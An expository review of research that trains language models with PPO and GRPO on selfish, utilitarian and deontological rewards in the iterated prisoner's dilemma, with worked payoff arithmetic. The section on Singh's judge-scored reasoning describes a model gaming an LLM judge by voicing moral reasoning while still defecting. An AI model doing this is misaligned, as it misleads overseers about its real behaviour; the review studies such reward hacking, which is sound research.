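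This baseline is cruder than a good value head because it ignores what has already happened in a game. Suppose three rounds remain, and the model has just defected against tit for tat. If it cooperates from now on, it earns 0, 3 and 3, or 6 in total. In the other games, both players have cooperated throughout and earn 9 over the same rounds. Returning to cooperation then has an advantage of −3, although it was the right move. Continuing to defect would have earned 3 points and an advantage of −6, so over many games cooperation still becomes more likely relative to defection. But this takes more games than it would with accurate predictions for each history.

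Piche and colleagues accept this drawback because value networks have often made language model training unstable or ineffective, as Garcia Segura and colleagues experienced. GRPO also saves the memory and computation that a value head needs, and sampling extra plays is easy when a program scores them. These advantages help explain why several studies of social dilemmas since 2025 have used GRPO instead of PPO.

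Software support also favours GRPO. Hugging Face's *TRL* overview now marks the library's PPO trainer as experimental, but not its GRPO trainer. The choice between the two methods probably affects the model's play less than the choice of which rounds' rewards to count. Given the same rewards and rounds, both methods push the policy in broadly the same direction, but counting rewards over a whole game instead of a single round can reverse the sign of a move's advantage.

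## Which rewards produce selfish or cooperative play?

PPO makes high-reward moves more likely, whatever the reward measures. So whether a model learns to defect or cooperate depends mainly on the reward.

### Four rewards for the same game

Tennant and colleagues trained separate copies of their model on four rewards:

- **Game reward:** the model's own points in the round. This is the selfish condition.
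- **Utilitarian reward:** the sum of both players' points. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall.
- **Deontological reward:** −3 if the model defects right after the other player has cooperated, and 0 for any other legal move. Deontological theories judge an act by whether it follows a moral rule.
- **Game plus deontological reward:** the model's own points, minus 3 if it defects right after the other player has cooperated.

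Any illegal output earned −6 instead. In two further conditions, the researchers trained the model with the game reward for 500 cycles and then switched to the deontological or utilitarian reward, to see whether it could unlearn selfish play.

The table shows the value of each reward for each of the two moves in a single round. Where a cell has two numbers, the first applies if the other player cooperates and the second if it defects.

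| Reward | Other player's last move | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Either | 3 or 0 | 4 or 1 | Defect, by 1 |
| Utilitarian | Either | 6 or 4 | 4 or 2 | Cooperate, by 2 |
| Deontological | Cooperated | 0 | −3 | Cooperate, by 3 |
| Deontological | Defected | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Game plus deontological | Cooperated | 3 or 0 | 1 or −2 | Cooperate, by 2 |
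| Game plus deontological | Defected | 3 or 0 | 4 or 1 | Defect, by 1 |

The utilitarian reward favours cooperation even with a defector, because each player who cooperates adds 2 points to the joint total. Training on this reward therefore gives a model no incentive to avoid being exploited.

The game plus deontological reward favours tit for tat, except for its cooperative opening. The model never makes a true first move, because each training cycle starts with a made-up previous round. Any penalty above 1 point would also favour tit for tat, since defecting gains only 1 point.

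Different payoffs can change these results. In Akata and colleagues' version of the game, defecting against a defector gains 5 points, so a penalty of 3 would not always make cooperation the better move after the opponent has cooperated. The utilitarian reward would also no longer favour cooperating with a defector, because either move gives the two players a total of 10 points.

After the opponent defects, the deontological reward is 0 for both moves. With a KL penalty, the best policy then keeps the reference model's odds of cooperating, so the reward does not determine whether the model forgives or retaliates. In practice, the same weights produce the model's moves after cooperation and after defection, so learning to cooperate after cooperation can also make it cooperate more after defection, as happened in Tennant and colleagues' training runs.

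The three moral rewards all favour cooperation after cooperation and differ only after a defection. But tit for tat soon stops defecting against a model that cooperates. If tit for tat also responds to the made-up round at the start of each cycle of five moves, about one in five moves by a model that always cooperates will follow a defection. Most of the training data therefore doesn't distinguish a rule-follower from a utilitarian.

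The rewards also differ in how clearly they reflect the model's own choice. Under the game reward, the model's move changes its score by 1 point and the other player's move changes it by 3. Under the utilitarian reward, each player's move changes the score by 2. The deontological reward depends only on the prompt and the model's move, so chance doesn't affect it. A value head can correct for the other player's influence if it can predict that player's move. Prediction is possible against tit for tat, because the prompt shows the move that player will copy, but harder against an opponent that plays randomly or is still learning.

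All of this applies to single rounds. If the program adds up rewards over a long game against tit for tat, the game reward favours cooperation too. The game plus deontological reward would then favour a more forgiving player than tit for tat, because after mutual defection, cooperating lowers the model's score by 1 point in the current round but raises it from 1 to 3 in every later round.

### Where the rewards came from

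The moral rewards come from earlier work on agents without language. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run reward for each move in each situation. The previous round has four possible outcomes and the agent has two moves, so it learns only eight estimates. Pairs of agents played 10,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt or chicken. The researchers call the moral rewards intrinsic because they represent an agent's own values instead of the points scored in the game.

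The utilitarian and deontological rewards used the same formulas as in the later work, but with different numbers. The penalty for defecting after cooperation was 5, about as much as the highest payoff in any of the three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection paid 2 points each and a lone cooperator got 1, so the utilitarian reward favoured cooperation by only 1 point.

Tennant and colleagues also tried three rewards based on virtue ethics, which judges an act by the character it expresses:

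- **Virtue-equality:** 1 minus the difference between the players' points divided by their sum. Equal payoffs earn 1.
- **Virtue-kindness:** 5 points for cooperating, whatever the other player has done.
- **Virtue-mixed:** the average of the two, with the kindness reward scaled down to 1.

In that prisoner's dilemma, the equality reward is 1 when both players cooperate or both defect, and 0.4 otherwise, so it favours matching the other player's current move. The mixed reward favours cooperation by 0.8 against a cooperator, but by only 0.2 against a defector. The equality formula divides by zero when both players get 0, as they do after mutual defection in some versions of chicken.

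*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) lists further candidates. One is the lower of the two players' payoffs, based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose a distribution without knowing which share will be theirs. With the payoffs in the table above, this reward would favour cooperation by 3 against a cooperator and defection by 1 against a defector. Against an opponent that keeps repeating its last move, a follower of Rawls would therefore play exactly like a selfish player with a rule against betrayal, so moves in one game can't show which moral theory produced them.

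Researchers can also use such formulas without reinforcement learning. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated the best moves for two kinds of player in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate them. One player was purely selfish, and the other was *homo moralis*, which economists define as a player who gives some weight, κ, to what it would earn if the other player acted the same way. In the game in the table above, cooperation is the better move for *homo moralis* whenever κ is above one third. Imitation has a practical advantage over reinforcement learning because the training data contain the right move from the start, so the model does not have to find it by chance.

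### Rewarding the reasoning behind a move

All of these rewards score only the move. An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, object that ignoring the reasoning makes it harder to understand how a model reached its decision. Tennant and colleagues had no reasoning to score, since their prompt told the model not to explain itself and they cut off its output after two tokens.

An and Du trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on written moral dilemmas, each with two options. They separately rewarded the model for choosing the option that fits a given moral theory and for reasoning in that theory's terms. They used 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, and had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through each one as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, so the utilitarian answers reflect Claude's interpretation of utilitarianism.

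Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, brought the idea back to the prisoner's dilemma. The model plays against tit for tat and gives reasons for its move, and a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acts as judge and scores the reasoning from 0 to 4. The reward is

R = game payoff + 0.5 × judge's score

The judge scores the reasoning on how consistently it follows deontological principles, how good it is, and whether it supports the move. It also deducts points for attempts to game the score.

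With the payoffs in the table above, defecting still gains 1 point. The judge would have to score the cooperative answer more than 2 points higher than the defecting one for cooperation to give the higher reward. Suppose the judge gives 1 to a blunt answer and 3 to one that discusses fairness, regardless of the move. The model then gains a point by discussing fairness and another by defecting, so the best policy is to do both. A model can therefore learn to use moral language while still defecting. The check on whether the reasoning supports the move makes this harder, but a model can also learn to justify defection in moral terms, for example as a fair response to an earlier betrayal.

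Singh believes that something like this happened in a model with 2 billion parameters. The standard deviation of its judge scores across training episodes was only 0.01, compared with 0.04 and 0.05 for the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models in the same family. When every answer gets nearly the same score, the scores provide little signal for changing the model's moves. Singh concludes that the small model learned to express ethical reasoning without acting on it, and that small experiments may therefore underestimate the effect of such rewards.

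The evidence for this is weak. Singh credits the 2-billion-parameter figures to Tennant and colleagues, whose experiments had no judge, so it is unclear where the scores came from. The spread across episodes may also understate the differences between single answers, which PPO learns from. Singh trained on batches of 32, and if the figure for an episode is an average over its batch, single answers could vary several times as much.

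The scale of the scores is also uncertain. The average scores in Singh's paper are between 0.34 and 0.56, which would be very low if the maximum were 4. If Singh rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1 before training, the judge could add at most half a point, too little to outweigh the gain from defecting.

Larger variation would not solve every problem. Singh points out that a model can learn surface features that the judge scores highly, such as length, hedging or the names of ethical theories. It can also drift towards the judge's moral views. Singh did not compare the scores with human moral judgements, so the experiment cannot show how far those views differ from people's.

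A judge does have one clear advantage over a penalty for breaking a rule, because the penalty has no effect on a model that already keeps the rule. Singh's 27-billion-parameter model cooperated in more than 95 per cent of rounds before training. In one experiment, a reward for moral moves would have applied to only 10 of 3,040 answers, whereas the judge scored all of them. After training with either kind of reward, however, the model responded differently to moral scenarios outside the game.

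### Explicit rewards or human preferences?

Tennant and colleagues present their formulas as an alternative to training on human preferences. Preference data is expensive, and the values a model learns from it depend on the raters. Raters may not represent the people the model affects, and they often disagree with one another or contradict themselves. A formula costs almost nothing to apply, and anyone can read it and object to it. The workshop abstract *Moral Intrinsic Rewards for Automated Alignment of LLM Agents* adds that training with such rewards can run automatically.

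The argument about cost is convincing for games, where a program can score thousands of moves very quickly. The argument about transparency applies to the reward but not to the trained model. The deontological formula clearly gives 0 for both moves after a defection, but nobody can tell from it which move the model will choose. A model trained on preferences has the same problem and an opaque reward as well, so explicit rewards remove one of two sources of uncertainty.

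The main practical objection, which Tennant and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone has to specify a reward for each environment. People can compare two answers on almost any subject, but the utilitarian formula needs a number for each player's outcome. In a negotiation or a medical decision, finding those numbers is most of the moral problem. The deontological rule needs only the other player's last move, though someone still has to decide what counts as cooperating. The researchers expect this rule to be easier to apply where an agent cannot see the other players' payoffs.

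In one of Tennant and colleagues' test games, each player gets 4 points if both choose the move labelled "defect" and 1 point if both choose "cooperate". The deontological formula would still penalise a model for choosing "defect" after the other player has cooperated, even though both players must choose "defect" to reach the best result.

The formulas also simplify the theories they are named after. The deontological reward has a single rule, which depends only on the other player's last move and ignores who started the conflict. If the model betrays a cooperator, it loses 3 points once. When the other player retaliates, the model can defect again without penalty. It can also exploit a tit-for-tat player who is about to return to cooperation, because that player's last move was a defection. Few people who believe in moral duties would say that this behaviour fulfils them. The utilitarian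 reward treats points as welfare and ignores how they are distributed, so 4 points for one player and none for the other are as good as 2 each.

Tennant and colleagues did not claim to capture the theories in full. In their 2023 paper, they call the rewards "simplified yet representative" and warn that blindly following a norm can do harm if it is too narrow. They have since offered several replies to these objections.

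Language may make it unnecessary to write a reward for every situation. A language model represents different environments in the same vocabulary, so Tennant and colleagues hope that a value learned in one game will carry over to others. They tested this on four other games, but An and Du find the evidence for generalisation hard to assess because these games look so similar to the one used in training. The workshop abstract proposes training in many diverse environments as the next step. That would be a better test, but it would require writing many more rewards, which is the work that generalisation is meant to avoid.

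Another reply is to combine explicit principles with learning. In their paper on hybrid approaches, Tennant and colleagues describe a range of methods, from fixed rules to values inferred entirely from human data. Fixed rules can contradict one another, and rule-writers cannot foresee every situation. Tennant and colleagues give the example of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's law that a robot must not harm a human, because harm means different things in different places. Models that rely only on learning can pick up values nobody intended. Intrinsic rewards fall in between, because people choose the principle and the model learns from experience how to act on it.

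In *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) concede that explicit rewards are simple, inflexible and unable to adapt to different users. They propose adding reward models learned from people's preferences to a foundation of explicit values. This would cover more situations, but it would also bring back some of the cost and opacity that the formulas were meant to avoid. Much would depend on which part of the reward carries more weight when the two conflict. Singh's reward raises the same issue on a small scale, because it combines a readable payoff with an opaque score, and the balance between them depends on the weight of 0.5.

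Tennant and colleagues explicitly leave aside the question of whose values should go into the reward formula and treat the values as interchangeable. This makes the method flexible, but it also means the same code can train either a utilitarian or a selfish player.

### The prompt asks for the highest score

Tennant and colleagues' training prompts asked for the highest score even when the reward was moral, which makes the results harder to interpret.

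The game reward favours the same moves as the prompt. In a single round, defecting is the correct answer to the question, so a model that learns to defect may only have learned to do what the user asked, in the required format. Its defection is therefore not evidence of a selfish disposition.

A model that cooperates after training with a moral reward appears to put a moral value above an explicit request for points. This would be a strong result, given how easily a similar request made larger models defect in Pal and colleagues' experiments. But the model may simply have learned to ignore the request, since it appears in every prompt and paying attention to it never makes a difference. The model may also have learned that "score" in this kind of prompt means the joint score, or that "action1" is the right answer to any prompt in this format.

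Cooperation may not conflict with the request, since against tit for tat it earns more in the long run than constant defection. The prompt states that the two players have met before, but not how many rounds remain or how the other player behaves. A model that cooperates could therefore be acting in its own long-term interest.

The selfish and moral models had different rewards, and following the request in the prompt helped the selfish model but may have hurt the moral ones. To separate these effects, researchers could train models on each reward with several prompts, one asking for the highest score, one for the highest joint score and one only for a choice. If a model trained on the utilitarian reward cooperates under every prompt, it has at least learned something that does not depend on the request. A model trained on the game reward was following instructions if it stops defecting once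 the request is removed.

The published tests don't quite isolate the effect of requesting the highest score. All the games with a payoff table repeat that request. Some other test prompts, including one about two flatmates who have to clean their flat, omit both the request and the numerical payoffs, so either omission could explain a change in behaviour.

Tennant and colleagues also tested whether a moral instruction could replace the training. They told the untrained model that it was either a deontological person who returns kindness or a utilitarian who maximises everyone's payoffs, then asked for the highest score as before. The test gave no usable comparison, because the untrained model was no better at producing legal moves with the moral instruction than without it. Even a clear result would have been ambiguous, because the moral instruction conflicts with the request for the highest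 score. Whether moral rewards achieve more than a well-written prompt therefore remains open for this model.

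## What did training against a fixed opponent produce?

The models that Tennant and colleagues trained against tit for tat learned to play roughly as their rewards favour in a single round. The selfish model defected, the utilitarian and deontological models cooperated, and the model with the mixed reward did each about half the time. But the deontological model cooperated more than its rule required, and the selfish model learned a strategy that earns few points against tit for tat.

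### The training runs

Tennant and colleagues repeated every kind of training with five random seeds and report the averages. Each run had 1,000 cycles of five moves, and each cycle began with a made-up previous round. These made-up rounds kept exposing the model to situations that its own play would have eliminated. Without them, a model that always defected would soon have stopped seeing a tit-for-tat opponent cooperate.

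To save memory, the researchers stored the model's weights in 4 bits each and accumulated gradients over four steps. They left most other PPO settings at the TRL library's defaults. Hugging Face's manual for a slightly earlier version lists a learning rate of 0.0000141, four passes over each batch and a clipping limit of 0.2. The researchers also tried a LoRA rank of 4, no reward scaling, and penalties of −15 and −100 for illegal output, then kept the combination that trained most stably.

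The prompt text named the two moves in random order, but the payoff table always listed "action1", the cooperative move, first. To check whether the labels influenced the result, Tennant and colleagues repeated the selfish training with the labels' meanings swapped. The model cooperated slightly more at the beginning but still ended up defecting nearly 100 per cent of the time, so the reward determined where selfish training ended, whichever label stood for defection.

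The early difference may mean that the untrained model favoured "action2", which stood for defection in the main runs and cooperation in the reversed ones. If so, the moral rewards had to overcome this preference. But the researchers reversed the labels only for the game reward, so they did not check this for the moral models.

### What each reward produced

Tennant and colleagues plotted the frequency of each move and described the end of training in words. The table compares their descriptions with the best play for each reward when each round is considered separately.

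| Reward | Best play in a single round | Play after training against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Always defect | Defected nearly every time |
| Deontological | Cooperate after cooperation, either move after defection | Almost never defected after cooperation, and preferred cooperation in general |
| Utilitarian | Always cooperate | Reached mutual cooperation |
| Game plus deontological | Copy the other player's last move | Cooperated in about half of its moves, and avoided defecting after cooperation |

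The deontological model learned its rule quickly. Its extra cooperation probably carried over from prompts that showed cooperation, since both moves earn the same reward after a defection.

This by-product may not last. When Tennant and colleagues tested the trained models with new labels against a random opponent, the deontological models mostly defected after the opponent defected, though they still followed their rule. Their cooperation rate during training would have made them look more forgiving.

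The utilitarian model took longer to settle, as one would expect with a reward that also depends on the other player's move.

### Why the mixed reward led to cooperation half the time

A cooperation rate of 50 per cent could come from a model that chooses at random. It could also come from a model that follows a strict rule, because two tit-for-tat players who start from a random previous round cooperate exactly half the time. There are four equally likely starting points:

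- If both players cooperated in the made-up round, they cooperate in all five rounds.
- If both defected, they defect in all five.
- If only the opponent cooperated, the model cooperates in rounds one, three and five.
- If only the model cooperated, it cooperates in rounds two and four.

The model's cooperation rates are 100, 0, 60 and 40 per cent, which average 50.

Tennant and colleagues report that the model cooperated and defected with equal probability across the five runs but avoided defecting against a cooperator. In slides for a conference talk, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) call this a "50%-50% Cooperate-Defect strategy" with the same exception. The exception distinguishes the rule from random choice, because a model that chose every move by coin flip would defect after about half of the opponent's cooperative moves.

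In fact, the two reported facts leave little room for anything except tit for tat. Suppose a model always cooperates after cooperation and cooperates with probability q after defection. Its expected rate of defection over the five rounds is

[ 2(1 − q) + 2(1 − q)² + (1 − q)³ ] / 10

The powers appear because forgiveness has lasting effects. If the model forgives a defection, tit for tat cooperates in the next round, and the model then cooperates too. The model defects in 50 per cent of rounds when q is 0 and in about 41 per cent when q is 0.1. A model that forgives each defection with probability 0.5 would defect in 16 per cent.

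In this set-up, a model that never defects after cooperation must cooperate at least half the time on average. If five runs all follow this rule and their average is one half, each must be close to the minimum, and so close to tit for tat. A mixture of runs that always cooperate and runs that always defect would give the same average, but the runs that always defect would break the rule in one fifth of their moves.

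The calculation assumes that tit for tat also responds to the made-up round. If it opened each cycle with cooperation, two tit-for-tat players would cooperate 70 per cent of the time, so the reported rate of one half supports the assumption. But the published descriptions are approximate, and would also fit a model that occasionally cooperates after its opponent defects or defects after its opponent cooperates.

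A model card published under the name moralgym describes a similar experiment with GRPO. The reward combined normalised game points with a 0.75 deduction for defecting after cooperation, and the opponent was again tit for tat. The same Gemma model learned to copy the opponent's last move exactly. But Mistral-7B, trained the same way, cooperated in 98 per cent of its answers. It cooperated every time it followed a defection, although defecting would have earned it more in that round.

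This is weak evidence, because the card describes only one trained model of each kind. Training also lasted only 70 steps, and three quarters of the made-up opponent moves were cooperative, so neither model was trained on many defections. Still, the evidence suggests that the reward alone does not determine whether training leads to tit for tat or to unconditional cooperation.

### Why the selfish model defected against tit for tat

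Defecting earns 1 extra point in the current round, but tit for tat then defects in the next one. How a selfish player should weigh these effects depends on its discount factor γ, the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now. γ ranges from 0, where only the current round matters, to 1, where all rounds matter equally.

If the game has no fixed end, and tit for tat opens by cooperating, the two constant strategies earn these discounted totals:

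Constant cooperation: 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3 / (1 − γ)

Constant defection: 4 + γ + γ² + … = 4 + γ / (1 − γ)

Cooperation is at least as good when

3 / (1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ / (1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3γ, so γ ≥ 1/3. When γ = 1/3, both strategies are worth 4.5 points. This threshold matches the earlier one for the probability of another round, because γ and that probability scale future points in the same way.

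With these payoffs, cooperating lowers the player's score by 1 point in the current round, whatever the opponent does. Tit for tat responds by cooperating in the next round, which gives the player 3 points more than if it had defected. Each act of cooperation therefore adds 3γ − 1 to the player's discounted total, regardless of what happened before. If the discount factor γ is above one third, a selfish player should cooperate every time, even after mutual defection, and can't do better by mixing the two moves.

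In a game known to last 20 rounds, without discounting, constant cooperation against tit for tat earns 60 points and constant defection earns 4 + 19 = 23. The best plan is to cooperate for 19 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 61 points, because the opponent has no later round in which to retaliate. A player maximising its total score would therefore behave almost exactly like a moral one.

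The same holds for the short cycles in the experiment. The next table gives the expected results of three strategies playing five rounds against tit for tat, averaged over the four possible made-up rounds.

| Strategy | Own points per round | Joint points per round | Share of moves that break the deontological rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1.3 | 2.2 | 20% |
| Tit for tat | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0% |
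| Always cooperate | 2.7 | 5.8 | 0% |

By this calculation, the model trained on its own points earned less than half the points of an unconditional cooperator. Constant cooperation also beats tit for tat on the mixed reward over a whole cycle. Neither strategy ever incurs the penalty, but constant cooperation earns 2.7 per round and tit for tat earns 2.0.

Tennant and colleagues explain the selfish result by saying that the defecting policy forms a classic Nash equilibrium against tit for tat. That is correct if each round is a separate game, because defection is then dominant. In the repeated game, a selfish player with γ above one third could gain by switching to cooperation, so constant defection against tit for tat is not an equilibrium.

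### Selfish or short-sighted?

The evidence suggests that training scored each round separately, which would explain the model's play. Tennant and colleagues define every reward by the payoffs or moves at a single time step and mention no sum over later rounds. According to Hugging Face, TRL's PPO trainer needs one number for each pair of prompt and answer. Its update function takes lists of prompts, answers and scores, with nothing to mark one pair as the next round of the same game. This agrees with Garcia Segura and colleagues' account of the library.

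The effective discount factor between rounds was 0, although TRL's default settings include a discount factor of 1. TRL applies that factor between the tokens of one answer, and each answer in this experiment was only two tokens long. Applied between rounds, a factor of 1 would mean valuing the last round as highly as the first.

A program could get around this by adding later payoffs to the score before passing it to the library. With these payoffs, adding a third of the next round's points would make a selfish player indifferent between cooperating and defecting against tit for tat. Any larger share would favour cooperation, and a model trained on it might stop defecting without any moral reward.

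"Selfish" is an accurate name for the reward, but it overstates what we know about the model. Training never gave the model a reason to consider later rounds, so we can't tell from its defection whether it would sacrifice another player's interests for its own long-term gain. It may only have learned to take the extra point available immediately. It would have been a poor choice for a user who wanted an agent to maximise a total score.

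The same limitation affects the utilitarian model, which also learned from one round at a time, even though Tennant and colleagues describe consequentialist rewards in their slides as aiming at a long-term outcome for society. They contrast these with deontological rewards, which concern what is right "here & now". The utilitarian model could learn to cooperate because cooperating immediately adds 2 points to the joint total. If the benefit of helping arrived only several rounds later, this training would not reward the model for helping.

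Researchers could separate selfishness from short-sightedness by training two copies of the model to maximise their own points, one in each round and the other over the whole game. If the first defected against tit for tat and the second cooperated, the difference would come from the time horizon alone. Researchers could then train models against an opponent that never retaliates. A far-sighted selfish model should learn to defect, whereas a utilitarian one should still cooperate.

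### Opponents that never retaliate

Tennant and colleagues also trained models against three opponents whose moves do not depend on the model's play: one that chooses at random, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. For completeness, they trained with each of the four main rewards against each opponent, and published the results as curves without numerical values or commentary.

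The expected results of these runs follow from the rewards. The percentages below are the cooperation rates of a model that perfectly learns the best single-round play, assuming that the random opponent cooperates half the time and every cycle starts from a random round.

| Opponent | Game | Deontological | Utilitarian | Game plus deontological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 0 | At least 50 | 100 | 50 |
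| Random | 0 | At least 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Always cooperates | 0 | At least 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Always defects | 0 | At least 10 | 100 | 10 |

The game reward favours defection against all four opponents when each round is considered on its own. A far-sighted selfish player would treat tit for tat differently, but should still defect against the other three, because its moves don't affect what they do later. Runs against those three therefore can't distinguish far-sighted selfish models from short-sighted ones.

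The last column shows why a cooperation rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent. A model that copies the other player's last move would cooperate 90 per cent of the time with an opponent that always cooperates and 10 per cent with one that always defects. An observer who saw only one of these games could wrongly conclude that the model cooperates, or defects, whatever its opponent does.

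The opponent also determines what a model can learn. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the model sees a defection only in the made-up rounds, in about 500 of the 5,000 prompts in a full run. The mixed reward then provides little training in retaliation, and the habit of cooperating may spill over to the few prompts that call for retaliation. Against an opponent that always defects, the deontological penalty can apply to only a tenth of the moves. The other moves earn a reward of 0 whatever the model does.

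Random play gives the most even coverage, with about half the prompts following each move throughout training. It also separates a rule-follower from a utilitarian better than tit for tat does, because the opponent keeps defecting even when the model cooperates. But it makes the game reward noisy, because the value head cannot predict the opponent's move. Cooperating also never makes a random opponent more likely to cooperate later, so random play would be poor training for reciprocity even if the program added up rewards from later rounds.

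### Can a moral reward undo selfish training?

Tennant and colleagues use "unlearning" for the runs that switched from the game reward to a moral one after 500 cycles. They define this as changing which principles take priority in the model's decisions. They did not try to remove knowledge from the model, which is what the word often means in machine learning.

The researchers report that both rewards reduced the selfish play "to some extent", but the models cooperated less than those trained on a moral reward from the start. When they tested the finished models later, however, the two groups played similarly.

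The switched models had only half as many cycles with a moral reward, and Tennant and colleagues attribute the shortfall during training to this difference. The shortfall therefore does not show that the selfish strategy was hard to remove. A fairer comparison would be between a switched model at the end of its run and a purely moral model at cycle 500, when both have had the same amount of moral training. If the switched model still cooperated less, the earlier selfish training would be the likely reason.

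The switch to the utilitarian reward gave especially variable results. Tennant and colleagues suspect this is because utilitarian play generally takes longer to learn, which leaves the model unstable for a time after the switch. Lack of exploration may also have contributed. By cycle 500, the selfish model defects almost every time, so few batches contain a cooperative move that the new reward could reinforce.

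The deontological reward depends less on such accidents. When a model always defects against tit for tat, one fifth of its moves come after the opponent has cooperated, so it loses 3 points on each of those moves from the first cycle after the switch. As long as the value head predicts a higher reward than the model receives, each penalty makes that defection less likely, even if the model never tries cooperating.

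Part of the change could also come from removing the old reward. The KL penalty pulls the model towards the copy from before any game training, so once nothing rewards defection, this pull alone might make the model defect less. To measure the effect, a researcher could replace the game reward at cycle 500 with one that only penalises illegal output. If cooperation rose more under a moral reward than under this one, the difference would be due to the reward's moral content.

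These experiments show that a model's play can change a great deal after as few as 2,500 moves. This would be useful to a developer who found that an agent had picked up an unwanted habit. But a short period of selfish training might undo a model's moral training just as easily. Tennant and colleagues did not test this.

The results also do not show what happened to the selfish strategy inside the model. Training may have overwritten it, or the model may have learned to cooperate on this kind of prompt while keeping the old behaviour for others. A simple test would be to train the model on the game reward again. If it went back to defecting in far fewer cycles than it took the first time, some of the selfish training would have survived.

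## What happens when both players learn?

When two players each train on their own points in the prisoner's dilemma, they usually end up defecting against each other, even if training counts their points over a whole game. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two copies of Gemma this way, and each finished with 1 point a round, a third of what each would get if both cooperated. When one copy also learned to influence the other's training, it scored almost 4 points a round and the other scored almost none.

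### Why a second learner makes the environment shift

Tit for tat responds to a given move the same way throughout training, but a learning opponent changes with every update. Each batch shows how the opponent played before its latest update, so the advantages are slightly out of date when the model learns from them. The value head also predicts rewards based on how the opponent used to play. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) point out that standard reinforcement learning algorithms often fail when several players learn at once because they assume a stable environment.

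*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "naive learner" for a player that adjusts its weights to raise its own expected reward while treating the other player as a fixed part of the environment.

In a single round with the payoffs that Tennant and colleagues used, a player's expected score is 1 + 3y − x points, where x is its own probability of cooperating and y is the other player's. A naive learner controls only x, so it lowers x, and the other player does the same, which lowers y. Each update improves a player's score against the opponent it has just met, but both scores fall as both players keep updating. If both start out cooperating 80 per cent of the time, each earns 2.6 points on average. At 40 per cent each earns 1.8, and at zero each earns 1.

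### Why counting the whole game is not enough

Over several rounds, a player's moves can also affect how the opponent plays later in the same game. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p after the player has cooperated, and with probability q after the player has defected. Cooperating once costs the player 1 point now, and raises its chance of receiving 3 points in the next round by p − q. Without discounting, the gain is

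3(p − q) − 1

Effects on later rounds can change the size of this gain or loss but not its sign. Cooperation therefore earns more than defection only if p − q is above one third. Against tit for tat the difference is 1, but there is no particular reason to expect an opponent at the start of training to reciprocate so consistently. If it cooperates 60 per cent of the time after cooperation and 40 per cent after defection, cooperating loses 0.4 points. Training then makes the player defect more, whatever happened in the previous round. The same applies to the opponent, so both may stop cooperating before either has learned to reciprocate.

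Even strong reciprocity may not last. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, cooperating gains a player 1.1 points whether the other player has just cooperated or defected. Both players therefore learn to forgive defections, which narrows the gap between p and q that made cooperating worthwhile. Cooperation survives only if defections die out before the players become too forgiving. Mutual defection is much more stable, because p and q are both close to zero and a player that tries cooperating loses a point.

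Foerster and colleagues showed that two learning players can end up defecting even without noisy training data. They gave two randomly initialised players the exact gradient of their total discounted reward in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, so neither player had to estimate it from sampled games. Over 50 runs, the players learned to defect with high probability and averaged about −2 points a round, the payoff for mutual defection in that version of the game.

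The researchers' remedy, LOLA, adds a second term to the naive learner's update:

change in θ₁ = δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' weights, V₁ and V₂ are their expected total rewards, and δ and η are step sizes. A naive learner uses only the first term. In the second term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much player 1 would gain from a change in player 2's weights, and ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ measures how player 1's weights affect the direction in which player 2 learns. Two LOLA players learned tit for tat. Researchers call LOLA's general approach opponent shaping. LOLA is impractical for language models because, as Piche and colleagues note, the computing resources it needs grow with the square of the number of weights.

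### Two learning models with moral rewards

Tennant and colleagues also trained pairs of language models at the same time. The results resembled those against tit for tat with the game and deontological rewards, but the models defected slightly more with the utilitarian and mixed rewards. Switching from the game reward to a moral reward halfway through again somewhat reduced selfish play.

The selfish models had a reason to defect against any opponent, because their reward scored each round separately. The second learner may therefore not have contributed to their defection. A changing opponent adds noise to the utilitarian reward but not to the deontological one, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

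The extra defection may also have simpler causes. Batches were smaller in these runs, so each model learned from about 3,000 moves rather than 5,000. That may have been too few for the utilitarian reward, which models learn from more slowly. With the mixed reward, some of the extra defection may be correct play. If the other model defects more often than tit for tat would, more prompts show a defection, and defecting is the better reply to those prompts.

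### Two selfish models trained with PPO

Garcia Segura and colleagues provide a better test, because their version of PPO adds up rewards over a game of 20 rounds. They used the same payoffs as Tennant and colleagues and trained two copies of Gemma-2-2b-it, each with its own adapter, updating the weights after each set of five parallel games. The prompt gave the payoffs and the previous round's moves, then asked for C or D. It did not ask for the highest score, as Tennant and colleagues' prompt did, so the models learned to defect without an explicit request for points.

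After training, each pair played 100 games. Both players earned 1.00 points a round in all five runs, which means constant mutual defection.

The untrained model's behaviour helps explain this. For later experiments, Garcia Segura and colleagues measured how often it cooperated after each outcome, using three pairs of letters as names for the moves. The table gives these probabilities, assuming the researchers list the model's own move first, as they do in its prompts.

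| Labels (cooperate, defect) | Both cooperated | Only the model cooperated | Only the opponent cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, K | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| N, Y | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
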